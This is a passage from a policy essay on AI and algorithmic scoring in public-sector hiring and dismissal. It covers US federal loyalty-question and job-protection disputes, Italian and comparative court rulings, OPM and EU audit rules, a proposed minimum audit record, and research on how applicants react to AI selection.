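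The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom practice with the EVAAS scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the ratings were not an independent check on the scores. Similarly, reviewers in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed biased recommendations, but Houston's supervisors may have had orders to follow the software.

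The two sides later settled. The American Federation of Teachers, the Houston teachers' national union, says the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

### Better results in Washington

Public schools in Washington, DC, were equally tough and got better results. Their appraisal system, IMPACT, began in 2009–10 and combines pupils' progress with classroom observations and a rating of professionalism. The Fordham Institute's *Teacher turnover, teacher quality, and student achievement in DCPS* explains that the district dismisses teachers it rates "ineffective". "Highly effective" teachers can get bonuses of up to $25,000 and a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

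High teacher turnover usually harms pupils, but *Teacher turnover under IMPACT improved student performance, study says* (Booren, 2016) reports that it helped them in this case because weak teachers left. The threat of dismissal also led more low-performing teachers to leave voluntarily and improved the performance of those who stayed, according to a summary from the University of Virginia. Education Next's *D.C.’s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017) reports that about 90 percent of the turnover among low performers was in high-poverty schools. These schools therefore had the most to gain, and would have suffered most if the ratings had been wrong.

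The statistical model may account for little of IMPACT's effect. IMPACT also included feedback, observations and large raises. The district later gave test-based measures less weight, and researchers at the University of Virginia and elsewhere found similar effects on weak teachers in data from 2013 to 2017. Still, IMPACT is good evidence that a public employer can improve a service by making it easier to remove poor performers, if the ratings measure their work.

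### Reports of AI monitoring in the US government

In the US federal government, by contrast, some reported uses of AI had more to do with cutting staff or finding political opponents. In February 2025 OPM emailed federal employees asking them to list about five things they had done the previous week. NBC News reported that an LLM would read the replies and help decide whose work was necessary. The email is on the public record, but the report about the LLM relied on unnamed sources. Elon Musk, who then led the government's cost-cutting drive, DOGE, described the email as a basic check on whether employees could reply at all.

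That April, Reuters reported an allegation much closer to a loyalty test. Its sources said Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. This did not fully answer the allegation, since AI could flag messages and a person could then decide what to do about the employee.

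There was better evidence for a plan at the State Department, because Reuters had seen an internal cable describing it. Under the plan, the department's chatbot, StateChat, would select the diplomats who sit on promotion panels, and the panels would still decide the promotions. This could stop a senior official from filling a panel with friends, but only if someone outside that official's control set the criteria and could check the selection.

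### An essay on the President's policies

The government has openly asked applicants about the President's policies. On 29 May 2025 the White House and OPM issued the Merit Hiring Plan, which added four short essay questions to advertisements for most federal jobs at grade 5 or above on the 15-grade General Schedule. PEER's *Merit Hiring Plan* (2025) reproduces the wording. The third question begins, "How would you help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", and asks applicants to name one or two that are significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out. The other three cover the applicant's commitment to the Constitution, how the applicant would make government more efficient, and work ethic.

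Applicants had 200 words for each answer and had to certify that they had not used AI or a consultant, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump’s Executive Orders*. An answer that short can show enthusiasm for a policy but not much about how the applicant would implement it.

OPM then softened the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* reports that OPM told managers in a new memo not to score the answers and to treat them like a cover letter. An OPM spokeswoman said the questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test". Virginia Tech's *New Questions on Federal Job Applications* quotes further guidance in which OPM restricted the answers to the hiring manager and the agency's leaders and forbade using them as an ideological test. In April 2026, OPM (2026) confirmed that agencies had to include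 the questions in most advertisements but could not reject anyone for leaving them blank.

Those safeguards have a weakness. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, issued in February 2026, includes the essay answers in the package that agencies review before approving a job offer. A political appointee could reject a candidate over an answer without scoring it, and nobody could then audit how much the answer had counted. Applicants also can't know whether a blank answer will count against them, so they may feel pressure to answer even an optional question.

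Three unions sued in November 2025. They claim that the question compels political speech, discourages people with other views from applying and unlawfully collects information about applicants' beliefs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. The government replied that there was no evidence the question had hurt anyone's chances of being hired, according to Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*. But applicants would struggle to find evidence of such harm if agencies keep no record of how they use the answers.

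On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Boston, George O'Toole, blocked OPM from enforcing the requirement to ask the question while the case continues. By then it had appeared in more than 70,000 job advertisements, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. But O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026). Those answers may be more useful to a political employer now than they would have been ten years ago, because few agencies could have spared the staff to read thousands of essays for signs of loyalty, whereas an LLM could sort them in hours. Under OPM's guidance, people still read the answers.

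### Policy officials without job protection

The government has also made it easier to dismiss some senior officials. In February 2026 OPM issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees whose work influences policy. On 3 June President Trump moved about 8,000 people into it. Nearly all were at grade 15, the top of the General Schedule, and included heads of policy offices, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The administration's original plan involved roughly 50,000 people (Bednar, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026).

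These officials are now at-will employees, so the government can dismiss them without giving a reason. They can no longer appeal their removal to an independent body. Defense One (2026) reports that if they report wrongdoing, their complaints go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An official who accuses the agency's leaders of favouritism may therefore have to rely on a lawyer who works for those leaders.

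The Houston ruling would probably do little to help policy officials who are employed at will. The teachers had a right to due process because their contracts protected their jobs, and at-will employees normally have no such protection. If an agency used a secret score to choose which of these officials to dismiss, they might never learn that the score existed.

Some legal limits are still in dispute. In October 2026 another federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled against dismissals in which the administration had bypassed civil service law by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Accepting that argument, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", Wagner reports. The ruling doesn't decide whether the new category is lawful, which OPM bases on an exception in civil service law for policy posts.

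### Democratic control or patronage

The administration mainly argues that voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and that unelected officials should not be able to block it. OPM adds in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) that supervisors find it very hard to remove employees for poor performance or misconduct. It wants to be able to dismiss those in important posts who do their jobs badly or "obstruct the democratic process". OPM says that the posts remain career jobs under the rule and that agencies fill them on a nonpartisan basis.

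This is a serious argument, because a civil service that ignores elections is hardly democratic, and a head of policy can delay a programme in ways that are difficult to prove at a hearing. IMPACT also suggests that the threat of dismissal can improve performance. The essay question can also be defended, since a neutral official ought to be able to explain how to implement a policy she voted against.

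Critics see a return to patronage. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the new category would let the government treat career officials as political appointees and dismiss them for reasons of "political patronage and personal loyalty". *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (Ascher and Harris, 2025) calls the essay question an unlawful loyalty test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring* warns that the essays and political approval of some appointments could weaken the distinction between career staff and party appointees.

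The two sides could agree that officials must carry out lawful instructions and still disagree about what counts as evidence that they will. One way to tell responsiveness from loyalty is to consider how an official would be rated after a change of president. An official who competently implements the policies of two successive presidents is responsive and should get a good rating from both, but she would do badly on a loyalty test under at least one of them. By that standard, an appraisal based on whether officials met deadlines and followed lawful instructions would be compatible with a merit system. Asking applicants which of the President's orders are significant to them comes closer to a loyalty test, because people who agree with the orders will find it easier to answer well.

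The design of the new category gives critics another reason for concern. Houston's district had to state its reason for seeking to dismiss a teacher, so the teacher could contest it. If the government need not state a reason, outsiders would see no difference between a dismissal for obstruction and one for voting the wrong way. Researchers could still compare departures with past performance ratings and party registration, but they would need records the government may not want to release.

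### When the criterion itself is loyalty

Software can easily count displays of loyalty, as an app in China shows. In January 2019 the Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo, which gives users points for reading articles and watching videos about the party and its leader, Xi Jinping, and for taking quizzes on them. The New York Times reported that April that some government offices made employees who fell behind write reports criticising themselves. The app is fairer than EVAAS was in Houston in that it treats everyone alike and employees can easily see how to raise their scores. But a tax inspector's points don't measure how well he inspects taxes, and they may not reflect his real beliefs either, since he can earn just as many without believing what he reads.

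A government could make a loyalty test much harder to notice by combining it with a test of ability. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 500 posts, and a program scores each of them on ability and on the political enthusiasm of their essay. The two scores are unrelated and follow normal distributions with the same spread. The program adds them using fixed weights, and the top 500 applicants get the jobs.

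| Weight on loyalty | Average ability of those hired (standard deviations above the average applicant) | Share of jobs going to the more loyal half of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.06 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.05 | 59% |
| 30% | 1.90 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 98% |

If loyalty had a weight of 30 percent, the more loyal half of applicants would get about four in five jobs, but the people hired would be only slightly less able. A government with enough applicants could therefore have a service that was both capable and partisan, and anyone who judged the system by its recruits' performance might conclude that it worked well. Under the patronage of Brazilian mayors, by contrast, less competent supporters gained the most.

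The usual tests of hiring software would not reveal a fault in a program that scored applicants on political loyalty. The program could score identical applications the same, ignore names, sex and race, and keep perfect records. An auditor who reran it would find that it followed its published criteria. A rejected applicant could see her marks and check the arithmetic, but an appeal would fail unless a law barred loyalty as a criterion.

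Human panels apply a loyalty test less reliably than software does. Some members would quietly ignore it, and others would forgive a dull essay from an excellent engineer. Schmitz and Bryson want to preserve this kind of variety. A consistent program makes no such exceptions, so the more accurately it measures loyalty, the fewer independent-minded people pass.

The same applies to officials already in post. In addition, if they believe that software scans their messages for signs of dissent, they have a reason to stop telling their superiors that a policy is failing. This is true even if the software works badly or doesn't exist, and officials who can't appeal a dismissal have the most reason to keep quiet.

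## What courts and audit rules demand

A candidate who loses a job because of a hidden loyalty score can challenge the decision only if the law forbids that criterion and she can find out that the software used it. Italian judges addressed both issues in 2019, in disputes over software that assigned schoolteachers to posts far from home.

### Italy's unexplained transfers

Italy's 2015 school reform, Law 107, included an extraordinary plan to hire teachers. The next year, the education ministry ran a national transfer round in which an algorithm assigned teachers to vacant posts based on their rankings and stated preferences. *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), a ruling by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, describes how the software moved one group of lower-secondary teachers to provinces further away than those they had requested, even though the requested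 provinces had vacancies.

The ministry argued that the algorithm simply put its directives in mathematical form. If so, the ministry should have been able to use them to explain each transfer, but it never did. The transfers may have had an innocent explanation, such as a rule that kept some posts for other groups of teachers, but nobody outside the ministry could check.

A regional court in Lazio ruled for the teachers in 2018. It distrusted automation in general, and in a related case in September 2019 it held that an algorithm could never give people the protections of ordinary administrative procedure (Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026). The Council of State disagreed. In April 2019 it had already accepted fully automatic decisions in standardised procedures that involve verifiable facts and no discretion, and in December it added that agencies could in principle use algorithms for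 discretionary decisions too. It wanted to encourage their use for tasks like assigning posts, because they save time and keep careless or dishonest officials from interfering.

The teachers won anyway. The claimants in the April case had proved particular breaches of the law, but in December the Consiglio di Stato held that it is enough to invalidate a procedure if nobody can understand how the algorithm assigned the posts. The ministry should have shown that what the software did was lawful instead of assuming it.

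The December ruling would help victims of patronage a great deal. To prove that a minister's friends got a bonus, a candidate would need records that only the ministry holds. Under the ruling, she can instead point to a result that makes no sense, and the ministry loses if it can't explain the result.

### Three conditions for an official algorithm

The court drew three principles mainly from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. One is that the rule must be knowable. People have a right to know that software is making a decision about them and to understand its logic. The agency has to disclose who made the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it treats as relevant and what priorities it follows. The agency must also translate the "technical formula" into the legal rule behind it, so handing over thousands of lines of code isn't enough.

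Another principle is that the decision must not rest on the software alone. Someone in the agency must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it, and the agency remains responsible for the decision.

The third principle forbids discrimination, including for political opinions or union membership. It therefore covers party patronage, which audits for race and sex would miss. It doesn't obviously cover favours for a cousin or an old classmate, but the duty to disclose the criteria might expose those.

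The Italian court gave no weight to the vendor's trade secrets, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public authority accepts the transparency that comes with it. The judge in the Houston teachers' case instead let the vendor keep its secrets but left the school district unable to rely on the scores. Galetta and D'Ancona interpret the Italian ruling as requiring agencies to provide the source code as well as an explanation.

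It is less clear how an agency could meet these conditions with an LLM. In a program with fixed rules, each step has a line of code that a programmer can explain in plain words. An LLM has billions of numerical weights, and a candidate couldn't learn from them why she scored 64. The agency could disclose the prompt, the model version and the criteria, but a strict court might not accept these as the rule that produced her score. Galetta and D'Ancona note that systems that learn from data raise quite different problems from those with fixed rules.

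The Council of State has accepted simple marking software more readily. In October 2019 it approved the automated marking of answer sheets in public competitions, because such marking leaves no room for discretion and protects candidates' anonymity. In September 2025 Italy also passed a general AI law, which allows public bodies to use AI only to support their work. The person who makes the decision remains solely responsible for it, and the agency must make sure people know how the AI works and that its use is traceable.

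### The same case in other countries

In *Case 3*, Zußner (2026) and specialists in ten other legal systems considered how their own courts would decide a hypothetical case much like the Italian one. A teacher, Caius, ranks near the top, but an algorithm sends him to a distant school he did not choose, while some lower-ranked teachers get their first choice. No official checks the result, and the authority hasn't published the criteria and refuses to show him the source code.

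| Legal system | Could Caius see the source code? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No | The court decides the case itself and gives its own reasons |
| China | Probably not, but probably the criteria and weights | The court may support a human check, but may not annul the decision |
| Estonia | Yes, online | Depends on how the court weighs the facts |
| EU institutions | Perhaps in part | Annulment for lack of reasons |
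| France | Yes | Full automation is lawful if the authority meets certain conditions |
| Germany | Perhaps some information about the process | The authority must decide again without the algorithm |
| Italy | Yes | Annulment, unless a law allows automation or an official took part |
| Netherlands | Yes, if he asks in time and shows why he needs it | Probable annulment |
| United Kingdom | Probably, if the vendor doesn't object | The authority must explain the unequal treatment |
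| United States | Unlikely | He probably loses |

Spain's contributor discusses only access to source code. A teacher asked for the code of a program that chose members of assessment panels, after the authorities had turned him down for a panel year after year. In 2017 Catalonia's transparency commission decided that the code was public information.

Source code may be of little use to Caius, since he might need an expert to read it and the authority could bring an expert who disagreed. French law entitles him to more practical information. If he asks, the authority must tell him how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which weights it applied to his case, and which operations it carried out.

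Even if Caius wins, he may not get the post. A German court could annul the assignment of the teacher who got the school Caius wanted, but would usually tell the authority to choose again, and the authority might make the same choice with better reasons. An Austrian court could replace the decision with its own. Similarly, Australia's promotion committees could give a job to the better candidate.

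The Estonian contribution describes a July 2023 case in which a Tallinn court considered how a public authority had placed pupils in schools, apparently to spread them evenly rather than to suit the children. The court held the authority responsible for the parameters it gives an algorithm, so it must correct the result if it sets the wrong task. By this reasoning, an agency with a captured scoring model could not excuse itself by showing that the software had followed its instructions.

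American applicants have a harder time because they usually need evidence of discrimination before they can get access to the software. One applicant for a medical training post at Rutgers University said that her mentors there had commented on her age. She lost, partly because Rutgers did not control the national algorithm that matched applicants with hospitals. Another applicant heard from a recruiter that a matching algorithm "did not work" and that women with career gaps were losing out, but in 2024 a federal court dismissed her claim of algorithmic bias as "entirely speculative".

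Caius also has an unusually easy case, since he can see that lower-ranked teachers got the posts he wanted. A candidate who loses a post to a hidden bonus can't see this, so she would have no reason to go to court in any of these countries. Somebody therefore has to examine the software before anyone complains.

### When an AI score counts as the decision

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), an OPM memo of 27 August, told US federal agencies how to apply an April 2025 AI policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Under that policy, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to employment. OMB presumes that AI used in hiring, promotion or dismissal is high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting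 why its use doesn't fit the definition and notifying its chief AI officer. Otherwise it must follow minimum practices for managing the risks or get a waiver.

In OPM's view, an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to ask what justified the decision. If officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact even if a person approved every result.

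For scoring, the test depends on the federal crediting plan, which sets out what earns points. An AI score can stay outside the high-impact category if an official can trace it to parts of the adopted plan and to the applicant's own answers, and can confirm that the plan yields that score. If nobody can trace the score, or if the AI is the only scorer and leaves nothing to review, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

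The tracing requirement is the most valuable part of the memo for a merit system. A secret 30-point bonus for members of a party's youth wing would not appear in the plan, and an official who added up the points would find the excess. The requirement offers no protection if the plan itself rewards loyalty. Agencies may also use AI to draft the plan, if officials check it against the job's actual duties before using it.

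An LLM could also pass the test too easily, because the reasons it gives for a score may not be the real ones. An official who reads only a justification that cites the plan would conclude that the score follows from the plan. Kupor makes this mistake more likely by allowing officials to review how a score came about "in summary form".

### Real review and ratification

Suppose Ruth and Carl apply for the same job. The crediting plan gives 10 points for each year of managing budgets, up to 40, and up to 30 points each for audit work and report writing. Applicants need 75 points to go forward. Ruth and Carl have each managed budgets for four years, but both list two of those years under the job title "programme coordinator", and the AI misses those years. It gives each applicant 20 points for budgets, 25 for audit work and 26 for reports, a total of 71.

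The official handling Ruth's case opens the application, finds the other two years and raises the score to 91. She notes the page and the part of the plan that justify the change. She bases the decision on her own reading of the evidence, so the AI's output is not its principal basis. The same would be true if she had checked the application carefully and found that 71 was right.

Carl's reviewer has 200 scores to certify that afternoon. He reads the AI's sentence about "two years of budget management", copies it into the file and approves the score. The AI's mistake is now the agency's reason for rejecting Carl. If the agency's officials usually review scores this way, the agency should treat this use of AI as high-impact.

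Carl's file looks much like one whose reviewer checked everything and agreed with the AI. Since people readily follow even biased recommendations, an auditor would need to know which documents Carl's reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often the reviewer changed a score. If re-marking a sample of the applications suggests that the AI gets 5 percent of scores wrong, the chance that 200 applications contain no mistakes is about 1 in 28,000. A reviewer who certified all 200 without a change would almost certainly have missed some. If the error rate were only 1 percent, the chance would be 13 percent, so a lack of changes would prove little.

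Real review also takes time that agencies want to save. At ten minutes each, reviewing the federal government's 22 million applications a year would take about 3.7 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 2,000 people. Agencies could save much of that time by reviewing only some applications, such as those near the cutoff, but then the AI would in effect decide the rest. Managers also have a reason to count a quick look as a review, because Kupor begins the memo by warning agencies that failing to adopt AI may be harming efficiency and quality.

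The memo leaves enforcement mostly to the agencies. Each agency decides whether its own use of AI is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OPM's model request for a waiver lists the controls that remain in place and includes a promise of a new assessment at least once a year. But the chief AI officer works for the agency, so an agency head who wanted fewer checks would have to persuade only a subordinate.

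Carl can't enforce any of this, because the memo expressly creates no right enforceable in court. Agencies must still keep each hiring action "documented and auditable" and leave existing routes for reconsideration open, but the memo adds no new ones. It therefore does little to restrain an agency that doesn't want to hire on merit, though it is useful guidance for one that does. Carl could still sue under another law, such as one against discrimination, if he had evidence.

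### Europe's duties and their start date

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply recruitment software and on employers that use it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Suppliers of such systems must evaluate them before sale, make sure the data are accurate and monitor their performance. Public employers must publish an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk to those rights, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal blog article *AI Recruitment Systems and Open Competitions*. They must also put a competent person in charge of oversight and, according to the EU contribution to Zußner, explain the system's role to the people it affects.

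These duties for recruitment systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 in July 2026. EU legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will supervise the rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one standard for high-risk systems.

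Systems put on the market before December 2027 have even longer to comply. The new rules apply to them only once their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry could therefore install a scoring tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the rules apply, perhaps through an election. Until then, candidates must rely mainly on national courts and data-protection law, including its limits on fully automated decisions. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces has applied since February 2025.

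The amendment also makes it easier to look for political bias. The European Union now allows employers as well as suppliers to process sensitive personal data, including political opinions, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A ministry could in principle compare its software's scores with party membership. It must first show that other data, such as anonymised records, wouldn't be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. But nobody else may access the data, which could exclude the independent auditor most likely to report a problem. The amendment also doesn't oblige employers to use this permission, and a ministry that favours its own supporters is unlikely to do so.

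Wolters Kluwer sensibly recommends that, for now, public bodies use only simple, transparent algorithms with regular audits, and avoid software that predicts personality. The same article suggests that AI could screen CVs and social media job profiles and invite the most suitable people to enter open competitions. That seems much riskier for a merit system, because whoever controlled the invitations could influence who takes the exam.

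South Korea has moved faster, and its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The Act treats AI that makes or strongly influences hiring decisions as "high-impact". Companies that develop or supply such systems must manage the risks, provide for human supervision, keep documents and, as far as technically possible, explain the main criteria behind a result. These duties resemble the European ones, but there is little evidence yet of how they work in public hiring.

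### How New York's audits worked

New York City tried a narrower approach in Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021. Employers that use automated tools to choose candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year by comparing how different sexes and racial groups fare. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

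Few employers seem to have complied. *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. The American contribution to Zußner cites the study as finding extremely low compliance and "limited value for job seekers".

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output largely determines the decision. Under the city's rules, this means the score is the only criterion, counts for more than any other or can overrule the rest. An employer can decide that its recruiters rely on their own judgement and that it therefore has nothing to audit, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right. OPM's "principal basis" test has the same weakness. A better rule would require a record for every tool that scores or ranks candidates, whatever weight the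 employer claims to give it.

People who think a tool discriminated against them can complain to the city's human rights commission, but Zußner reports no state or federal court case based on a breach of the law. Even full compliance would reveal little about patronage, because a published table of selection rates by sex and race doesn't show whether the software favoured a party's members, who changed its criteria, or whether a manager ignored its ranking.

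### Exams that keep their mark schemes secret

It would be unfair to hold software to a standard of openness that ordinary exams don't meet. In November 2025 a court in Seoul ruled on the case of a candidate who had failed the practical part of South Korea's medical licensing exam. fnnews' *Medical licensing exam candidate who failed by 0.1 point demands disclosure* (2026) reports that the candidate scored 717.897 points when the pass mark was 718. The candidate also passed only five of the ten stations, when at least six were required.

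The candidate asked how the examiners had scored the failed stations, including what they looked for, how many points each level of performance earned and what the cutoffs were. The exam institute refused, and the court upheld its refusal. The institute reuses questions from a bank, so the court feared that future candidates would prepare only for the items on the mark sheet. Writing new items every year would cost too much. The court also rejected partial disclosure, because candidates could work out the rest.

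These are good reasons not to publish the mark scheme. A doctor who has memorised a checklist may be less safe than one who can examine a patient, and publishing an AI interviewer's scoring guide would invite the same kind of coaching. The court's other reason was that scoring clinical skills is inevitably somewhat subjective, and disclosure would draw the institute into constant disputes. That is harder to accept, because candidates need a review more when the marking is subjective and an examiner can more easily favour someone.

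An independent review might have been better for both the candidate and the exam institute. An outside examiner could have seen the full mark scheme in confidence, re-marked the failed stations from whatever recordings or notes existed, and told the candidate whether the result was right. The exam would have stayed secret from future candidates. A government could have decisions made with selection software reviewed in the same way if it has kept the evidence.

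### The minimum record

An auditor needs six kinds of record to check an AI selection, whether the agency publishes them or not:

| Record | What the agency should keep | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The job requirements, weights, pass marks and any prompt, with the date and author of each change | Whether someone changed the rules after seeing who had applied |
| Version | The exact model or program, its settings and every update | Whether all candidates faced the same scorer |
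| Inputs | Each application, answer or interview as the software received it | Whether the software misread or missed something |
| Scores | Every score for each criterion, including those of rejected candidates, and the reasons the software gave | Whether the scores follow from the criteria and the evidence |
| Overrides | Every change to a score or departure from the ranking, with the name of the official and the reason | Who used discretion, and for whom |
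| Outcomes | Who got each post, who withdrew or appealed, and which posts the agency filled without the software | Whether a group gained an unexplained advantage, or hiring moved outside the system |

The records are useful only together. With the criteria, version and inputs, an auditor can run the software again and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the software is an LLM, the auditor should run it several times and check whether the original score falls within the normal range. If it doesn't, somebody may have altered the score or used a different model. The auditor can then use the records of overrides and outcomes to check whether the candidates the software ranked highest got the jobs.

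The agency should deposit the criteria and the model version with an independent body before applications open, so that a minister could not replace them later without leaving a trace. The vendor's contract should require it to keep the same model available until the deadline for appeals has passed.

Every applicant should know the criteria in advance, in as much detail as the agency can give without making the assessment easy to coach for. A rejected candidate should get her scores, the evidence the software used and the name of the official responsible. French law already provides something close to this. The auditor should see everything, including the vendor's code where the other records don't explain a result.

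Keeping the record would cost little compared with running the competition. The written applications and scores of 10,000 candidates would fit on a memory stick, although interview videos would take much more space. The agency would have to keep the files securely and delete them after a fixed period, because they contain so much personal information. That period should extend past the next change of government, when officials may be more willing to examine what their predecessors did.

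## Do candidates and citizens accept selection by AI?

Candidates and citizens usually make up their minds about a selection procedure without seeing any of the records that would let an auditor judge whether it deserves acceptance. Their opinion matters because distrust may keep able people from applying and can lead to street protests, as distrust of the exams did in Jharkhand.

### When candidates hear that AI is involved

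The most direct evidence from the public sector comes from *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (Keppeler, 2024), a field experiment with 2,000 participants designed with a public organisation. The organisation approached possible candidates instead of waiting for applications. Candidates were significantly less interested in an offer when it disclosed that the organisation had used AI.

Keppeler also found, in an exploratory analysis, that the AI could predict how well the organisation's leaders thought a person fitted the job. Candidates may therefore have disliked the idea of AI more than any change in who got an offer. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who apply on their own initiative, because someone who has spent a year preparing for a civil-service exam has more to lose by walking away than someone who receives an unexpected message.

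A larger field experiment, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, had a similar result with 4,562 jobseekers. About a quarter fewer took part when told that AI, rather than a human, would match them with employers. Participation was also higher among jobseekers who weren't told who did the matching than among those told it was AI, so an agency short of applicants has a reason not to disclose its use of AI unless the law requires it. The study links the response to how much competition jobseekers expected, so those who stayed away didn't necessarily think the AI was unfair.

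*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) examines which applicants an employer might lose by using AI to evaluate them. In an online experiment, participants wrote a job application, then chose between entering it in a competition for a larger payment and taking a safe alternative. Each participant made this choice for a human evaluator, for ChatGPT, and for two combinations of them. With ChatGPT alone, the share who entered the competition was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men than with a human alone. Fewer people also entered under the combinations than with a human alone.

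Irlenbusch and colleagues had every application scored, including those written by people who chose not to apply. ChatGPT scored women who disliked competition higher than any other group, but these women underestimated their chances and applied least often. A scoring tool can therefore favour a group and still discourage its members from applying.

Wider research has found similar reactions. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people. People rated decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy, and found the employers less attractive, though the results depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made. Some of this reaction may come from the AI label alone. *First Impressions Always Last* (Stahl, Koch and Kranz, 2026) found that people trusted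 a job description less, and were less inclined to apply, if a label said that AI had written it.

### What applicants mean by fair

Researchers who study applicants' reactions divide fairness into several judgements. Job-relatedness is whether the selection tests what the job requires, and chance to perform is whether candidates can show what they can do. Consistency is whether everyone gets the same treatment. Applicants also care whether the employer explains its decision and treats them with respect.

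Applicants seem to feel that AI gives them little chance to show their abilities. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies in which applicants doubted that AI could recognise charisma, social skills or whatever made them unusual. Some also missed being able to adapt to an interviewer's reactions. AI can also seem disrespectful. CUHK Business School describes three experiments in which nearly 700 people imagined a decision about their promotion or performance review. They reacted more negatively when AI made the decision, and one of the researchers, Choi Sungwoo, thinks employees feel that AI treats them as numbers.

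AI has an advantage in consistency. HKUST Business Review's *Bad News Seems Fairer When It Comes From AI* reports six experiments with more than 2,500 people, who accepted negative judgements more readily from AI than from a human manager because they thought AI was less emotional and more impartial. This seems to contradict the other experiments, but the situations differed. Participants here imagined, for example, that a colleague had taken credit for their work or that they had caused an accident. People in a dispute may mainly want a judge who doesn't take sides, whereas people facing an appraisal may want someone who understands their work. A candidate who suspects that the winner had friends in the ministry is probably more like someone in a dispute.

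The evidence on whether people see AI selection as job-related is mixed. Malin and colleagues cite research in which rejected applicants thought AI was fair because it considered mainly job-related characteristics. In an experiment from the thesis *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, AI's effect on whether participants thought the selection was job-related and gave them a chance to show their abilities depended on whether they had been hired or rejected. Zhao and Wei describe Chinese experiments in which people found algorithmic personnel decisions less transparent and their procedures less fair.

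Employers can't make candidates see hiring software as fair by announcing that it is unbiased. In a job-application exercise, researchers at the University of Kansas told some participants that the hiring manager had made 1,000 decisions and was known to be unbiased, which improved their opinion. When the researchers made the same claim about an algorithm, ratings of its fairness fell sharply.

### A human who can change the decision

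*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) measured what would make AI hiring more acceptable. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and said which of each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in six ways, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected.

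| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
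| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer explains the decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The fall in wrongful rejections would mean 200 fewer for every 1,000 qualified applicants. Job seekers valued a human decision about as much as this reduction, although nothing they read suggested that the human would correct any mistakes. They also made little distinction between a human who considers every application and one who sees only those the AI has passed, even though nobody reviews the AI's rejections in the second case.

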